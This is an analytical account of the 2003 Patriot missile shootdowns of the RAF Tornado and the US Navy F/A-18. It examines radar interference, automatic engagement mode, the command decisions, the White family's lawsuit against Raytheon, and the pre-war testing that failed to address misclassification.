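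On 25 March, Central Command's spokesman, Lieutenant Mark Kitchens, called the two events "separate and distinct" and said that everyone involved had acted according to their training. He denied that the events pointed to a failure in Patriot or in its ability to tell friend from foe. He said that investigators were looking for changes in procedure to protect both air crews and Patriot crews.

### How neighbouring radars could produce a missile track

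Interference is the main official explanation for the confusion on the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association, the history written by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which ran the Patriot force, described a "cluttered cyberspace" in which interfering electronic signals confused radars and communications. The command thought this might have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 and recommended studying it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots had already fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War, and that in 1992 an Army official acknowledged a link with signals from other American equipment.

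The following account of how stray signals can appear as a missile on a screen is a reconstruction based on how pulse radars generally work, and investigators have not confirmed it for Patriot. A radar measures distance by timing its own echo. It multiplies half the delay by the speed of light, so an echo that returns after one millisecond indicates an object 150 kilometres away. Suppose radars A and B stand near each other, cover the same part of the sky and use similar frequencies.

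1. B transmits a pulse. It reaches A's receiver directly or after bouncing off an aircraft.
2. A treats the pulse as an echo of its own last transmission. Because the two radars transmitted at different moments, A calculates the wrong distance. A timing error of 100 microseconds shifts the apparent object by 15 kilometres.
3. The gap between the two radars' pulses changes over time, so the apparent distance changes too. If the gap drifts by eight microseconds every second, the object seems to move at 1.2 kilometres a second, about the speed of a ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres.
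4. A's computer tries to join successive detections into a track. Most stray signals form no pattern and drop out. A few happen to fall along a plausible arc, and the software labels the result a ballistic missile.
5. The computer extends the arc in both directions to estimate a launch point and an impact point. The display then shows a false missile with the same details as a real one.

A battalion could make the problem worse by combining its batteries' data. If two radars produced false tracks in roughly the same place, the computer might match them and show them as one missile seen by two batteries. John Pike, whose organisation GlobalSecurity.org studies military systems, suspected something similar. He told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that the computer became confused.

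Spacing matters because halving the distance between two radars makes a direct signal four times stronger, and because nearby radars often search the same sky. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* does not discuss spacing, but it notes that units worked out "on the fly" how to fit their defences together with those of other Patriot battalions. Such hasty planning could easily leave radars too close together or pointing across one another.

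Interference may not have caused the false tracks, since it would have had to get past the varied frequencies and coded pulses that military radars use to keep out each other's signals. Some false tracks may have come from faulty equipment. According to the command's history, harsh conditions made Patriot radars malfunction regularly until two days before the invasion. Crowded skies could also explain why aircraft appeared as missiles. If a computer detects one jet and, two seconds later, mistakes a second jet three kilometres away for the first, it will calculate a speed of 1.5 kilometres a second. This error can occur without interference. It fits the remedy described in the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), which was software that improved the "correlation" of airborne objects, meaning the matching of reports that belong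 to the same object.

Recordings might have settled the matter, but Riggs's team often heard soldiers complain that the data recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

### Postol's argument about speed

Postol had criticised the Army's claims for Patriot since 1991, and he worked from published information. In April 2003 he suspected that the system was mishandling IFF replies. After the Ministry of Defence published its summary on the Tornado in May 2004, he raised a different problem with The Register, asking how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a supersonic missile. A HARM flies at about 2,000 feet a second, and the Tornado would have been flying at roughly 800. Because the crew had one minute to decide, Postol placed the Tornado 10 to 15 miles away at launch, whereas a HARM one minute from impact would have been 25 to 30 miles away.

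Either the radar measured the speed wrongly, as it might with interference, or the criteria did not require a target to move at a missile's speed. The Ministry's description of the criteria as "very broad" makes the second explanation more likely. In that case, the radar would have tracked the Tornado accurately, and the error would lie in the loose criteria. The speed limits have not been published.

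Postol went further than his evidence in two places. He stated that the crew had fired immediately, but the summary says only that they had about a minute. He also inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off, which the summary does not mention. The complaints Riggs heard in another unit make this believable but do not show that it happened.

### Who knew by 1 April

Patriot units in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion. Riggs quotes an internal Army report, *Initial Lessons Learned*, which the Army posted on its Fort Bliss website by mistake in November 2003. According to that report, nobody shared the experience with the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have minimised the problem. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* confirms that Patriot sites in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share information on anomalies with each other.

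In Kuwait, Fischetti's battalion and Raytheon's staff knew about the false missile tracks, as did any recipients of the daily reports who read them. After 22 March, whoever dealt with the automatic launch also knew. Pilots had told AWACS crews that Patriot radars had locked on to them. Central Command knew about the Tornado shootdown and the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. According to Dennis White, whose son Nathan was the Navy pilot killed on 2 April, pilots knew to be wary of Patriot but did not know that its screens were showing friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles.

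Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement in response to the false tracks. He describes the batteries as "weapons free", which he took to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down until it knew why it was shooting at aircraft. But Iraq was firing real missiles, and withdrawing Patriot would have exposed troops to them. Coyle argued more narrowly that if the system could not tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules. Requiring semi-automatic mode, for instance, would have prevented the launch of 22 March without taking any battery out of service.

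Some crews set their own limits on firing. Riggs's sources told him that on 3 April one battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while it was out of contact with its battalion. Its officers had the authority to fire but held back because they did not trust the system. By then the F/A-18 had been lost. On 1 April the only general restraint was the order to keep launchers on standby, which the battalion could lift with a single command.

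## The F/A-18 shot down on 2 April 2003

Ten days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battalion supporting the advance on Baghdad gave that command. Two missiles launched, destroying a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In April 2003, a Central Command spokesman told reporters that a Patriot had probably hit the aircraft, according to Fox News' *Centcom Patriot May Have Been Responsible for Downed U.S. Fighter Jet*. Central Command did not publish a summary of its investigation until 10 December 2004, when it posted one on its website. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) both quote the summary. The Post article also reports that General John Abizaid, who headed Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, and that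 his spokeswoman did not know the outcome of the review.

The unofficial accounts are more detailed. They come from Hawley, Riggs, and papers in a lawsuit against Raytheon. Riggs had left the battalion before that night and relied on unnamed sources. The lawsuit papers describe a Navy letter and other military documents.

### From the first report to the impact

White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Below them, the Army's 3rd Infantry Division was advancing north through the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad. Prewar intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads, and the Patriot crews were on high alert.

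Riggs dates the shootdown to just after midnight on 2 April, while a list of losses in FlightGlobal dates it to 3 April. Both could be nearly right, because shortly after midnight on 3 April in Iraq was still the evening of 2 April in universal time. None of the accounts gives clock times for the separate steps, but the order of the steps is fairly clear.

| Step | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A battery reports an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command post | Central Command, in The Washington Post |
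| 2 | The command post designates the path as a missile track | Central Command, in The Washington Post |
| 3 | Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reports a missile, aimed at itself and the unit it is defending | Central Command, in The Washington Post |
| 4 | The command post orders the targeted battery to "launch status" | Central Command, in NBC News |
| 5 | Two missiles launch, automatically | Central Command for the number, Hawley and Riggs for the automatic launch |
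| 6 | White sees the launches and tries to evade | Navy officials, through White's father, in NBC News |
| 7 | The missiles destroy the aircraft, and the crew's displays show the supposed missile as destroyed | Riggs |
| 8 | Another battery, about 100 miles south, holds its fire on the other F/A-18 | Riggs |

Riggs identifies the battery that fired as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. He says its crew were euphoric at first because they thought they had stopped a ballistic missile. Searchers recovered White's body from a lake west of Karbala on 12 April.

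Shortly before his death, White wrote to his mother about steering clear of Patriot batteries. According to his father, he radioed that he had seen two launches, which showed as white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and the missiles reached him in less than ten seconds. If they averaged a kilometre a second, which is a rough guess, he was within ten kilometres of the launchers when he saw the flashes. Anyone on the ground who wanted to stop the missiles had about the same ten seconds, or a little longer if White did not notice the launches immediately.

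### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

Keeping launchers on standby was supposed to prevent this kind of accident. After the Tornado's loss, commanders could have switched to semi-automatic mode, but Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements need more computer support than that mode provides, because the steps are too complex and too fast for people to carry out. Standby was a compromise that kept the automation but gave people time for a second look.

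It is uncertain how widely units followed this practice. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley called it standard in "some" units and attributed it to crews. In 2017 he described it as a decision that commanders had apparently made between the two losses. If settings varied between units, a tactical director could easily have been unsure how a particular battery had set its equipment.

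On the night of White's death, the tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that qualified for automatic engagement, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

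The safeguard had a weakness unrelated to this director's memory. With the launchers on standby, the person in charge authorised an engagement by changing a launcher's state, using a command that contained no reference to a target or to firing. The second look therefore had to come before the readiness order. Anyone who gave the order first, intending to examine the track while the launchers came up, had already authorised the engagement without that check.

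Other accounts suggest that the director may have meant to fire and used the readiness order to do so. NBC News quotes Central Command as writing that the command post's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", and The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The official phrase "launch status" fits either interpretation. Hawley is more specific about what the director intended, and his team interviewed people with knowledge of the incidents, but he does not say who told him.

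The remedy depends on whether the director intended to fire. If he did not, a clearer command or a visible warning about the mode might have saved White. If he did, he would have needed a reason to doubt the track.

Central Command also found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", without specifying which ones. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), written by a federal judge, describes a likely violation in its list of Raytheon's arguments in the lawsuit. Raytheon argued that a letter of 22 August 2003 from the commander of US naval forces in the region showed that the tactical director had apparently not "amplified" the track, or called up its detailed data, before firing, which broke the special instructions of the coalition's air commander. Riggs describes amplifying as pressing a tab on the console to learn whether the target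 was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. His sources told him that the missiles were leaving the launchers before anyone could check.

### A misclassified aircraft or a false track

In its summary, as reported by The Washington Post and NBC News, Central Command said the operators mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Hawley writes instead that the system reported a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, and that the battery fired at a target that did not exist. As the PAC-3 interceptor got close, its seeker searched for a ballistic missile, did not find one, and detected the F/A-18. In this account, the software never classified White's aircraft as a missile, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

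Several pieces of evidence favour a misclassified aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that Echo Battery's displays showed White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and that at Alpha Battery, 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 suddenly changed from an unknown target to a missile. According to Raytheon's summary, the Navy letter faulted the battalion's staff for not recognising that the target was taking evasive action. They could have seen this on their displays only if the track was following White's aircraft, or at least moved when he did. Hawley himself wrote in his 2011 article that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". That was one line of background in an article about training, so his explicit explanation in 2017 is a better guide to his view. He has not explained the change.

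According to Stearns, the Army concluded that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance. This conclusion supports Hawley's account of a false track but does not quite prove it, because interference might either create a track or distort the measurements of a real aircraft. It also makes it unlikely that the radar measured the F/A-18 accurately and the software only mislabeled it.

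The aircraft's speed and path are another reason to doubt a simple mislabelling. FlightGlobal reported in April 2003 that Patriot classified targets by speed, trajectory and altitude as well as IFF response. A descending Tornado could meet very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but a fighter cruising back to its carrier does not fly like a ballistic missile, which follows a steep arc at several times a jet's speed. The Washington Post noted that Central Command had not explained how anyone could confuse the two.

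Hawley's account also has a gap, because it depends on a coincidence. The seeker on a small missile can search only a limited part of the sky, so if the false track had nothing to do with White, he must have happened to be almost exactly where the interceptor was heading. Hawley accepts this and writes that the F/A-18 was "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

Postol's slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, offer an explanation that relies less on coincidence. In them, interference between two radars tracking the same aircraft produces a false target, or "ghost", beyond it. In his worked example, a jet flying at 0.85 times the speed of sound produces a ghost whose path resembles that of an Al Samoud or an Al Fatah, two short-range Iraqi missiles. Because the ghost lies in the same direction as the aircraft, an interceptor launched towards it from near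 the radar would tend to fly towards the aircraft too, and its seeker might detect the aircraft, the only real object there.

If Postol is right, White's aircraft caused the track, as Central Command's summary implies, but the computer was following something that did not exist, as Hawley says. The ghost would also have moved when White turned to escape, which might explain the Navy's remark about evasive action. Postol's explanation fits the public evidence better than either a misclassification of White's aircraft or a false track unrelated to it, but he called it a guess and had no radar data from that night.

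### What the dispute means for IFF

If the software misclassified the aircraft, investigators would need to know why White's transponder did not prevent the error. The transponder might have been off or broken, the battery might have lacked the codes, or the software might have given little weight to a reply when classifying ballistic missiles. Raytheon argued that White might not have switched his transponder on, and cited the Navy letter in support. It also noted, citing the same page, that AWACS was correctly tracking him as a friendly aircraft. This weakens Raytheon's suggestion but does not prove that the transponder was working, because an AWACS crew can carry an identity forward from earlier in a flight. A silent transponder also would not explain how a subsonic jet appeared to follow the path of a ballistic missile.

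If the track was false, IFF could not have helped in the usual way. Neither a false track nor a real ballistic missile has a transponder to answer a query, so the lack of a reply could not have helped the crew tell one from the other. Even a perfect transponder on the F/A-18 and a full set of codes in every battery would not have made this track look any less like a missile.

If Postol's explanation is right, IFF might have helped indirectly. A working transponder on White's aircraft would have replied from the same direction as the false missile but from a shorter distance. A friendly aircraft almost in line with an incoming missile is unusual enough to justify checking the missile track. The public record does not show whether Patriot's software compared the two or whether an operator could have done so in time.

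The protection for unidentified aircraft also did not apply to a track that the computer had labelled a ballistic missile. Captain Ben Martinez, who commanded a Patriot battery, told FlightGlobal that an aircraft with a failed IFF in a safe corridor would count as unknown and that crews could not engage it. AWACS or the air operations centre was supposed to identify it. Raytheon said the military had apparently decided not to restrict the airspace where the shootdown happened.

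### Two batteries and one mistake

Central Command wrote that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Riggs's sources said that the symbol on Echo Battery's display indicated that several batteries were tracking the target, and that the command post confirmed it. The crews had spent weeks learning to recognise false tracks, and the sources said that this track did not resemble any false track the crews had seen before.

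A second battery's report is strong evidence only if that battery was unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Here it might have, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and the same classification software. If their radars were interfering with each other, the same fault could have produced a false track at both. The command post had also designated a missile track before the second battery reported, and the battalion's data link carried tracks between units. The second crew may therefore have been looking at a symbol based partly on the first crew's report.

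As a hypothetical example, suppose that one missile symbol in ten is real, roughly the lower estimate implied by Riggs's count of false tracks, and that when a missile is real, a second battery also shows it 90 per cent of the time.

- If the second battery's errors are independent and it shows a given false missile only 5 per cent of the time, its report is 18 times likelier when the missile is real. The chance that the missile is real rises from 10 per cent to 67 per cent.
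- If both batteries share the cause of the error and the second shows the false missile 80 per cent of the time, its report is only 1.1 times likelier when the missile is real. The chance rises from 10 per cent to 11 per cent.

The operators would have seen two reports in either case. To judge how far they could rely on the agreement between them, they needed to know how often neighbouring batteries had shown the same false track. No public document suggests that the Army gave them that figure.

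The reports could be treated as partly independent because two radars some distance apart will usually place interference in different parts of the sky, and a computer should not match tracks that are far apart. If the batteries did report the same position, there was more reason to think something was there, but an aircraft could have produced matching reports as easily as a missile.

The size and layout of the Patriot force made shared errors more likely. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board suggested that the coalition had deployed too many Patriot units because it had overestimated the Iraqi military. Each extra radar in a crowded area adds a possible source of interference. Raytheon cited a sworn declaration by Fischetti, the battalion's commander, that the Army had deployed these batteries in a "novel and untried configuration". If so, the batteries were outside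 validated conditions before the first symbol appeared, and everyone who knew about the configuration could have known this.

### Other cues and who had them

The launch point and impact point on Echo Battery's display looked like further confirmation, but the computer had calculated both from the track itself, so any error in the track would make them wrong too. The table lists them with the other cues that might have raised doubts.

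| Cue | What someone could have learned from it | Public evidence that it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Launch point | Whether any other sensor had detected a launch there | On Echo Battery's display, according to Riggs |
| Predicted impact point | Little about identity, but it made the threat seem urgent | On Echo Battery's display, according to Riggs |
| Detailed track data | An aircraft's speed, if the track followed the aircraft | One tab away on the console, but apparently unread before launch |
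| The fighters' route | That two friendly jets were passing | Air controllers probably knew it, but no evidence shows that the battalion did |
| AWACS | That a friendly aircraft was near the track | AWACS was tracking White as friendly, according to the Navy letter |
| Satellite launch warning | That no missile had been launched | Unknown |
| Other tracks nearby | That friendly aircraft were in the area | On the batteries' displays, according to Riggs |
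| Evasive turn | That the target was not an unpowered missile | Only after launch, if the displayed track reflected the turn |

The AWACS crew had the most useful information because they already had the correct identity for White's aircraft, but the people deciding whether to fire did not have it. Stearns records Raytheon's argument that the military had made a tactical decision not to integrate Patriot with the rest of the air defence system, including AWACS. Even with a link, the people deciding whether to fire would have had to recognise that the friendly aircraft on one display and the missile on another were the same object. Otherwise, they might have tried to protect the aircraft by shooting down the apparent missile.

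It is harder to tell whether the crew had a satellite warning. Riggs's sources mentioned "further corroboration" that an enemy missile was on its way but did not say where the corroboration came from. A launch warning from outside Patriot would have given the crew a much better reason to fire, while another message from the command post would only have repeated what they already had. Postol's slides include a military timeline that puts the actual warning before impact at 30 to 45 seconds, which would have left the crew little time to ask questions.

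If the computer was following White's aircraft under the wrong label, the detailed track data would have shown a subsonic speed, and one press of the tab might have saved him. If it was following a ghost like the one in Postol's example, the data would have shown a missile's speed and made the crew more confident. The case against the director for not amplifying the track is strong on procedural grounds, but whether doing so would have saved White depends on what the system had classified, which remains unresolved.

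Alpha Battery's experience suggests that the check was worth making. Its crew were farther to the rear and had more time. According to Riggs, its officers had orders to launch at the other F/A-18, which the system now showed as a ballistic missile, but they waited to examine the flight data more closely. The standby practice was meant to allow this second look. The other pilot returned safely. Riggs does not say what the data showed, and the delay itself, rather than anything in the data, may have kept Alpha's officers from firing.

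### Whether the director should have ended the engagement

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board concluded that there was still enough evidence after the missiles had launched to justify stopping them. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and that many people in the Army had too much faith in the system.

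The director had the means to stop the missiles but lacked time. Citing the Navy letter, Raytheon described a "hold fire" order that makes missiles destroy themselves in flight and that someone could have given at any point before they reached the target. If White's report of the launches is a good guide, only about ten seconds passed between launch and impact. In that time the director would have had to see a reason for doubt, decide that it outweighed two batteries' reports of a missile aimed at American soldiers, and give the order. If Hawley is right that the director had not meant to fire, he first had to realise that missiles were in the air.

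The board's finding also depends on whether the director himself had sufficient evidence or whether it was spread across the coalition. An investigator with months to work can put together the AWACS track, the flight plan and White's evasive turn. Nobody had assembled that evidence for the director, and some of it may never have reached his console.

Hawley's charge of hindsight bias is less convincing as a defence of the decisions before launch. The special instructions already required operators to amplify a track. The battalion had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks, and Alpha's officers resisted an order to fire under similar pressure, though with more time. A board could therefore, without relying on hindsight, fairly criticise the director for skipping the check. The public evidence supports that criticism better than the one for which the board recommended a reprimand.

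According to Armed Forces Journal, the Army board also faulted the Patriot training he had received for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and remarked that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. This criticism is hard to reconcile with penalising one officer for failing to think critically within a few seconds. Hawley's team traced the crews' shortcomings to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

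Apparently no one acted on the recommendation. When Central Command published its summary, its spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father Dennis, who had flown in Vietnam, told The Washington Post he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### The lawsuit and the closed record

White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon on behalf of his estate and their three children, alleging that a Patriot malfunction had caused his death and that the company had known about the misidentifications. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the family had earlier written to Raytheon seeking a $20 million settlement. The company replied that the Army had known about Patriot's limits and accepted them, and that the operators could have prevented the accident by following procedures. Raytheon had an obvious interest in shifting blame to the Army, so the passages it chose from the Navy letter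 call for some caution, although the letter came from a senior commander outside the company.

The family's lawyers tried to question three current or former Army officers with first-hand knowledge of the shootdown, and Raytheon asked the Army for its investigation reports. Before either side got far, the Secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, claimed the state secrets privilege over Patriot's IFF and classification software and the battery's rules of engagement and orders. A court would have had to examine these to decide how the system had classified the aircraft and whether the crew should have fired.

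Stearns read a classified declaration in private and accepted the claim. He thought the family could make an initial case from public information, but that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. He dismissed the suit on 17 December 2008. Releasing the military's files might not settle the dispute about the track. Riggs's sources told him that none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night. If they were right, investigators had no recording of what Echo Battery's computer was tracking when its launchers came to ready, and had to infer the "electromagnetic anomaly" from other evidence.

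## What testing had shown before the war

Raytheon told the White family that the Army had known about Patriot's limits and accepted them. Whether that is fair depends on what tests and exercises had shown before March 2003. To call Patriot validated for Kuwait, the Army would have needed evidence that the system and its crews could tell missiles from friendly aircraft in automatic mode, in crowded airspace and near other Patriot radars. Most of the test reports are classified, but the public material contains several warnings and no sign that anyone had tested all these conditions together.

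### Where automatic mode came from

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that designers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against long-range nuclear missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The story rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, but he had worked on studies of Patriot since the late 1970s and is a credible witness.

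Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a system meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft flew and wasting an interceptor mattered far less than missing a warhead. Patriot operated lower down, where friendly aircraft and missiles flew in the same airspace and misidentifying a target could kill an ally. Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped how much this difference mattered.

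Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's preferred mode. Hawley's early studies suggested that it should not be, at least for conventional aircraft, because the logic could not reliably handle ambiguous tracks. When the first units received Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Designers had included it because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

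That guidance predated Patriot's role against ballistic missiles, which came with upgrades in 1988 and 1990. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraq's Scud missiles because people could not carry out the steps fast enough. This gave the Army a good reason to drop the old rule for ballistic missiles, but the war did not show that automatic mode was safe around friendly aircraft. No Patriot fired on an allied aircraft in 1991, though that may have owed more to the crews' orders than to the software. The news agency UPI, citing published reports, wrote in April 2003 that the batteries had been under "weapons hold", an order that lets a crew fire only in self-defence or on specific instruction. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode, which he attributes to classification and identification problems.

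Patriot's success against the Scuds was also doubtful. In 1992, according to UPI, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the intercept rate at closer to 9 per cent. The Army nevertheless trusted the system more after the 1991 Gulf War. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

In 1992, Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school. He concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using automatic mode as it had in the Gulf War. He urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. To support his case, he wrote a paper applying research on people and automation to air defence. It stayed unpublished until 2005, when he and two colleagues released a version as *The Human Side of Automation*.

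After the 2003 losses, Hawley gave his 1992 paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is reporting praise for his own work, and outsiders cannot compare the paper with events. He also writes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error people will make with automation, but not when or how often. The Army could have learned from his paper that crews would trust the computer too much, but only testing could have shown that a jet descending towards its base might look like an anti-radiation missile.

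### Exercises with friendly aircraft in the same sky

Exercises had shown the danger to friendly aircraft since at least 1988. Most of the publicly available figures come from UPI's article, which drew on a 1996 report by the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government, and a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major.

| Year | Set-up | Result reported by UPI |
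|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Exercise Green Flag: fighters stray into a missile zone while jamming blocks IFF and radio | Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly aircraft 50 per cent of the time |
| 1988 | The same situation with IFF restored | 6 per cent |
| 1993 | Patriot and other air defences operate among many friendly aircraft | "Unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide |
| 1995 | Simulation in which crews wait 60 seconds before firing | 86 per cent less fratricide, with no extra hostile aircraft getting through |
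| 1999 | Operational test of the PAC-3 radar | Failure rate 2.4 times higher than expected |

Green Flag simulated a battle in which fighters and missiles had separate zones. When fighters left their zone, batteries with working IFF fired on about one in seventeen of them. Without IFF, they fired on 50 per cent, about eight times as many. The Tornado's battery was in a similar position in 2003, with no IFF reply and no data link. The 50 per cent figure does not apply to the war, though, because the crews in Green Flag presumably took the strays for enemy aircraft, whereas the Tornado became a target because the software labelled it a missile. Green Flag does show that the military knew, 15 years before the war, how heavily the safety of friendly aircraft depended on one signal.

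The August 1993 exercise was closer to the crowded sky over Kuwait. The National Research Council called its results "disturbing" and blamed attempts to coordinate fighters and ground-based missiles in the same airspace. UPI does not give the rate of simulated fratricide, and because other air defence systems took part, it is unclear how much of it Patriot caused. The council also found that pilots became more vulnerable each time they switched air controllers. In his last email home, Nathan White wrote that he would change controllers and radio frequencies 12 times on the way to his target.

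Before the war, a Defense Science Board task force on combat identification reported "no crisis" that called for extraordinary action, though it asked for another $25 million a year for testing. It treated identification as a set of tools for the field commander, who had to set the rules of engagement to suit the situation. If the task force was right, the remedy for poor identification was stricter rules, which a commander could impose without waiting for better equipment.

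The 1995 simulation, presented at a workshop at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, tested one such rule as a way to protect aircraft whose IFF had failed. Friendly aircraft strayed from their expected routes for between 30 and 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off them for at least 90. A crew who waited could tell most friends from enemies by their behaviour, without a radio reply. But the rule requires time to wait, which a crew doesn't have when the system labels an aircraft as a missile. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and waiting 60 seconds would have used all of it.

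### What the Army's acceptance tests measured

The Army ran separate tests to decide whether each upgrade was ready for use. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996), written for the Army's evaluation command, describes one of these tests. Soldiers from part of a battalion were to fight simulated battles, track live aircraft without firing, and finally launch two missiles at two targets. The plan shows what the evaluators intended to measure but contains no results.

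The upgrade included new software that used flight profiles and other identification data to recognise anti-radiation missiles and the aircraft that might be carrying them. The very broad criteria that ZG710 met in 2003 may have come from this software, although the Army changed the system again in between.

Ash and colleagues listed several requirements for classification but left the percentages blank because they were secret. Patriot had to classify a given share of objects correctly as ballistic missiles or something else, and to recognise a given share of all anti-radiation missiles. Another requirement limited the share of "erroneous engagements", but the evaluators postponed it to a later test, when further identification software would be ready. The Army planned to release the 1996 upgrade that November, before the later test.

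The postponement matters because the other measures could make a system with poor discrimination look good. Suppose a test includes 10 anti-radiation missiles and 490 friendly aircraft, and the software labels all the missiles correctly but also labels 10 of the aircraft as missiles. It has caught every missile and classified 98 per cent of the objects correctly. Yet half of the objects it labels as missiles are friendly aircraft, and in a war where the enemy fires no anti-radiation missiles, all of them would be. Broader criteria help the software catch every missile but also lead it to mislabel more aircraft, and a limit on erroneous engagements would have penalised those errors.

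The pass mark was also relative to the previous version. Evaluators would judge mission performance favourably if the upgraded system classified and intercepted targets better. The system could therefore pass while still making too many errors to be acceptable over a crowded allied base.

Ash and colleagues planned to examine electromagnetic interference, which later became the main official explanation for the false tracks. They would record each incident and its effect on the mission, but the comparison they specified was of voice and data message exchange. They did not describe testing whether neighbouring Patriot radars could create false targets for one another. The test involved less than a full battalion, so it could not have reproduced conditions in Kuwait, where several battalions later operated side by side.

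The evaluation gave less weight to the crew than to the equipment. Mission performance, survivability and reliability were "critical" issues, while the soldiers' ability to do their tasks was an "additional" one. The evaluators would consider this issue satisfied if equipment design and health and safety showed no degradation, with other evidence in support. They would use surveys and questionnaires to help judge how easy the equipment was to use. Hawley criticises this approach because operators who do not know a new system well "don't know what they don't know". A crew might find a console easy to use without knowing that it sometimes misidentifies aircraft as missiles.

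The public figures from later tests show little about discrimination. The 1999 result in UPI's article apparently concerned radar breakdowns, and later testing brought the problem under control. The Los Angeles Times reported that the PAC-3 missile had undergone only four operational tests by April 2003. In these tests, two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Two of three PAC-2 missiles hit their targets, both drone aircraft. These are poor results for a missile going to war, but hit rates do not measure how often Patriot chose the wrong target.

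### Whether testers had already seen the fault

Paul Scharre makes a more direct claim in *Army of None*, which Ding quotes in *Machine Failing*. Scharre writes that the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles "had been identified during operational testing", but that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. If he is right, the Army knew about the fault that led the Patriot crew to fire on the Tornado, but had not told them.

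Hawley wrote in a 2007 study that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks. He reported that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that information about it did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures. His study is the best public source for these findings, and his team had reviewed test reports going back to the 1980s. The RAF board also criticized the Patriot crew's training, which is consistent with his account.

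Hawley's account is less specific than Scharre's. He does not name a test in which the system had identified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, or say how often this happened. But he writes that users were allowed to keep believing the system would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles, which implies that tests had shown such confusion. The two men are also not independent witnesses, since Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper. There is good evidence that testers had found misclassification and that crews did not hear about it. Testers had probably seen the exact error that killed Main and Williams, but this is unproven.

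Hawley also writes that test reports from before the war contained early signs of the human problems that appeared in Iraq. Developers and evaluators usually dismissed these signs as isolated training issues that schools or units could fix later, but mostly nobody did. Calling a fault a training issue allowed an upgrade to go ahead without a software change. It also made trainers responsible for errors they might never have heard of.

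Training could not easily fill the gap. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre for air power, quotes a PAC-3 platoon leader who found some of the training unrealistic because too much happened at once. He complained that "all it trains you to do is just react". This is one soldier's opinion, but it matches the Army board's criticism of rote drills. A crew that practises only against heavy attacks will learn to fire quickly but get little practice at doubting a single odd track among friendly aircraft.

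### What a realistic test required

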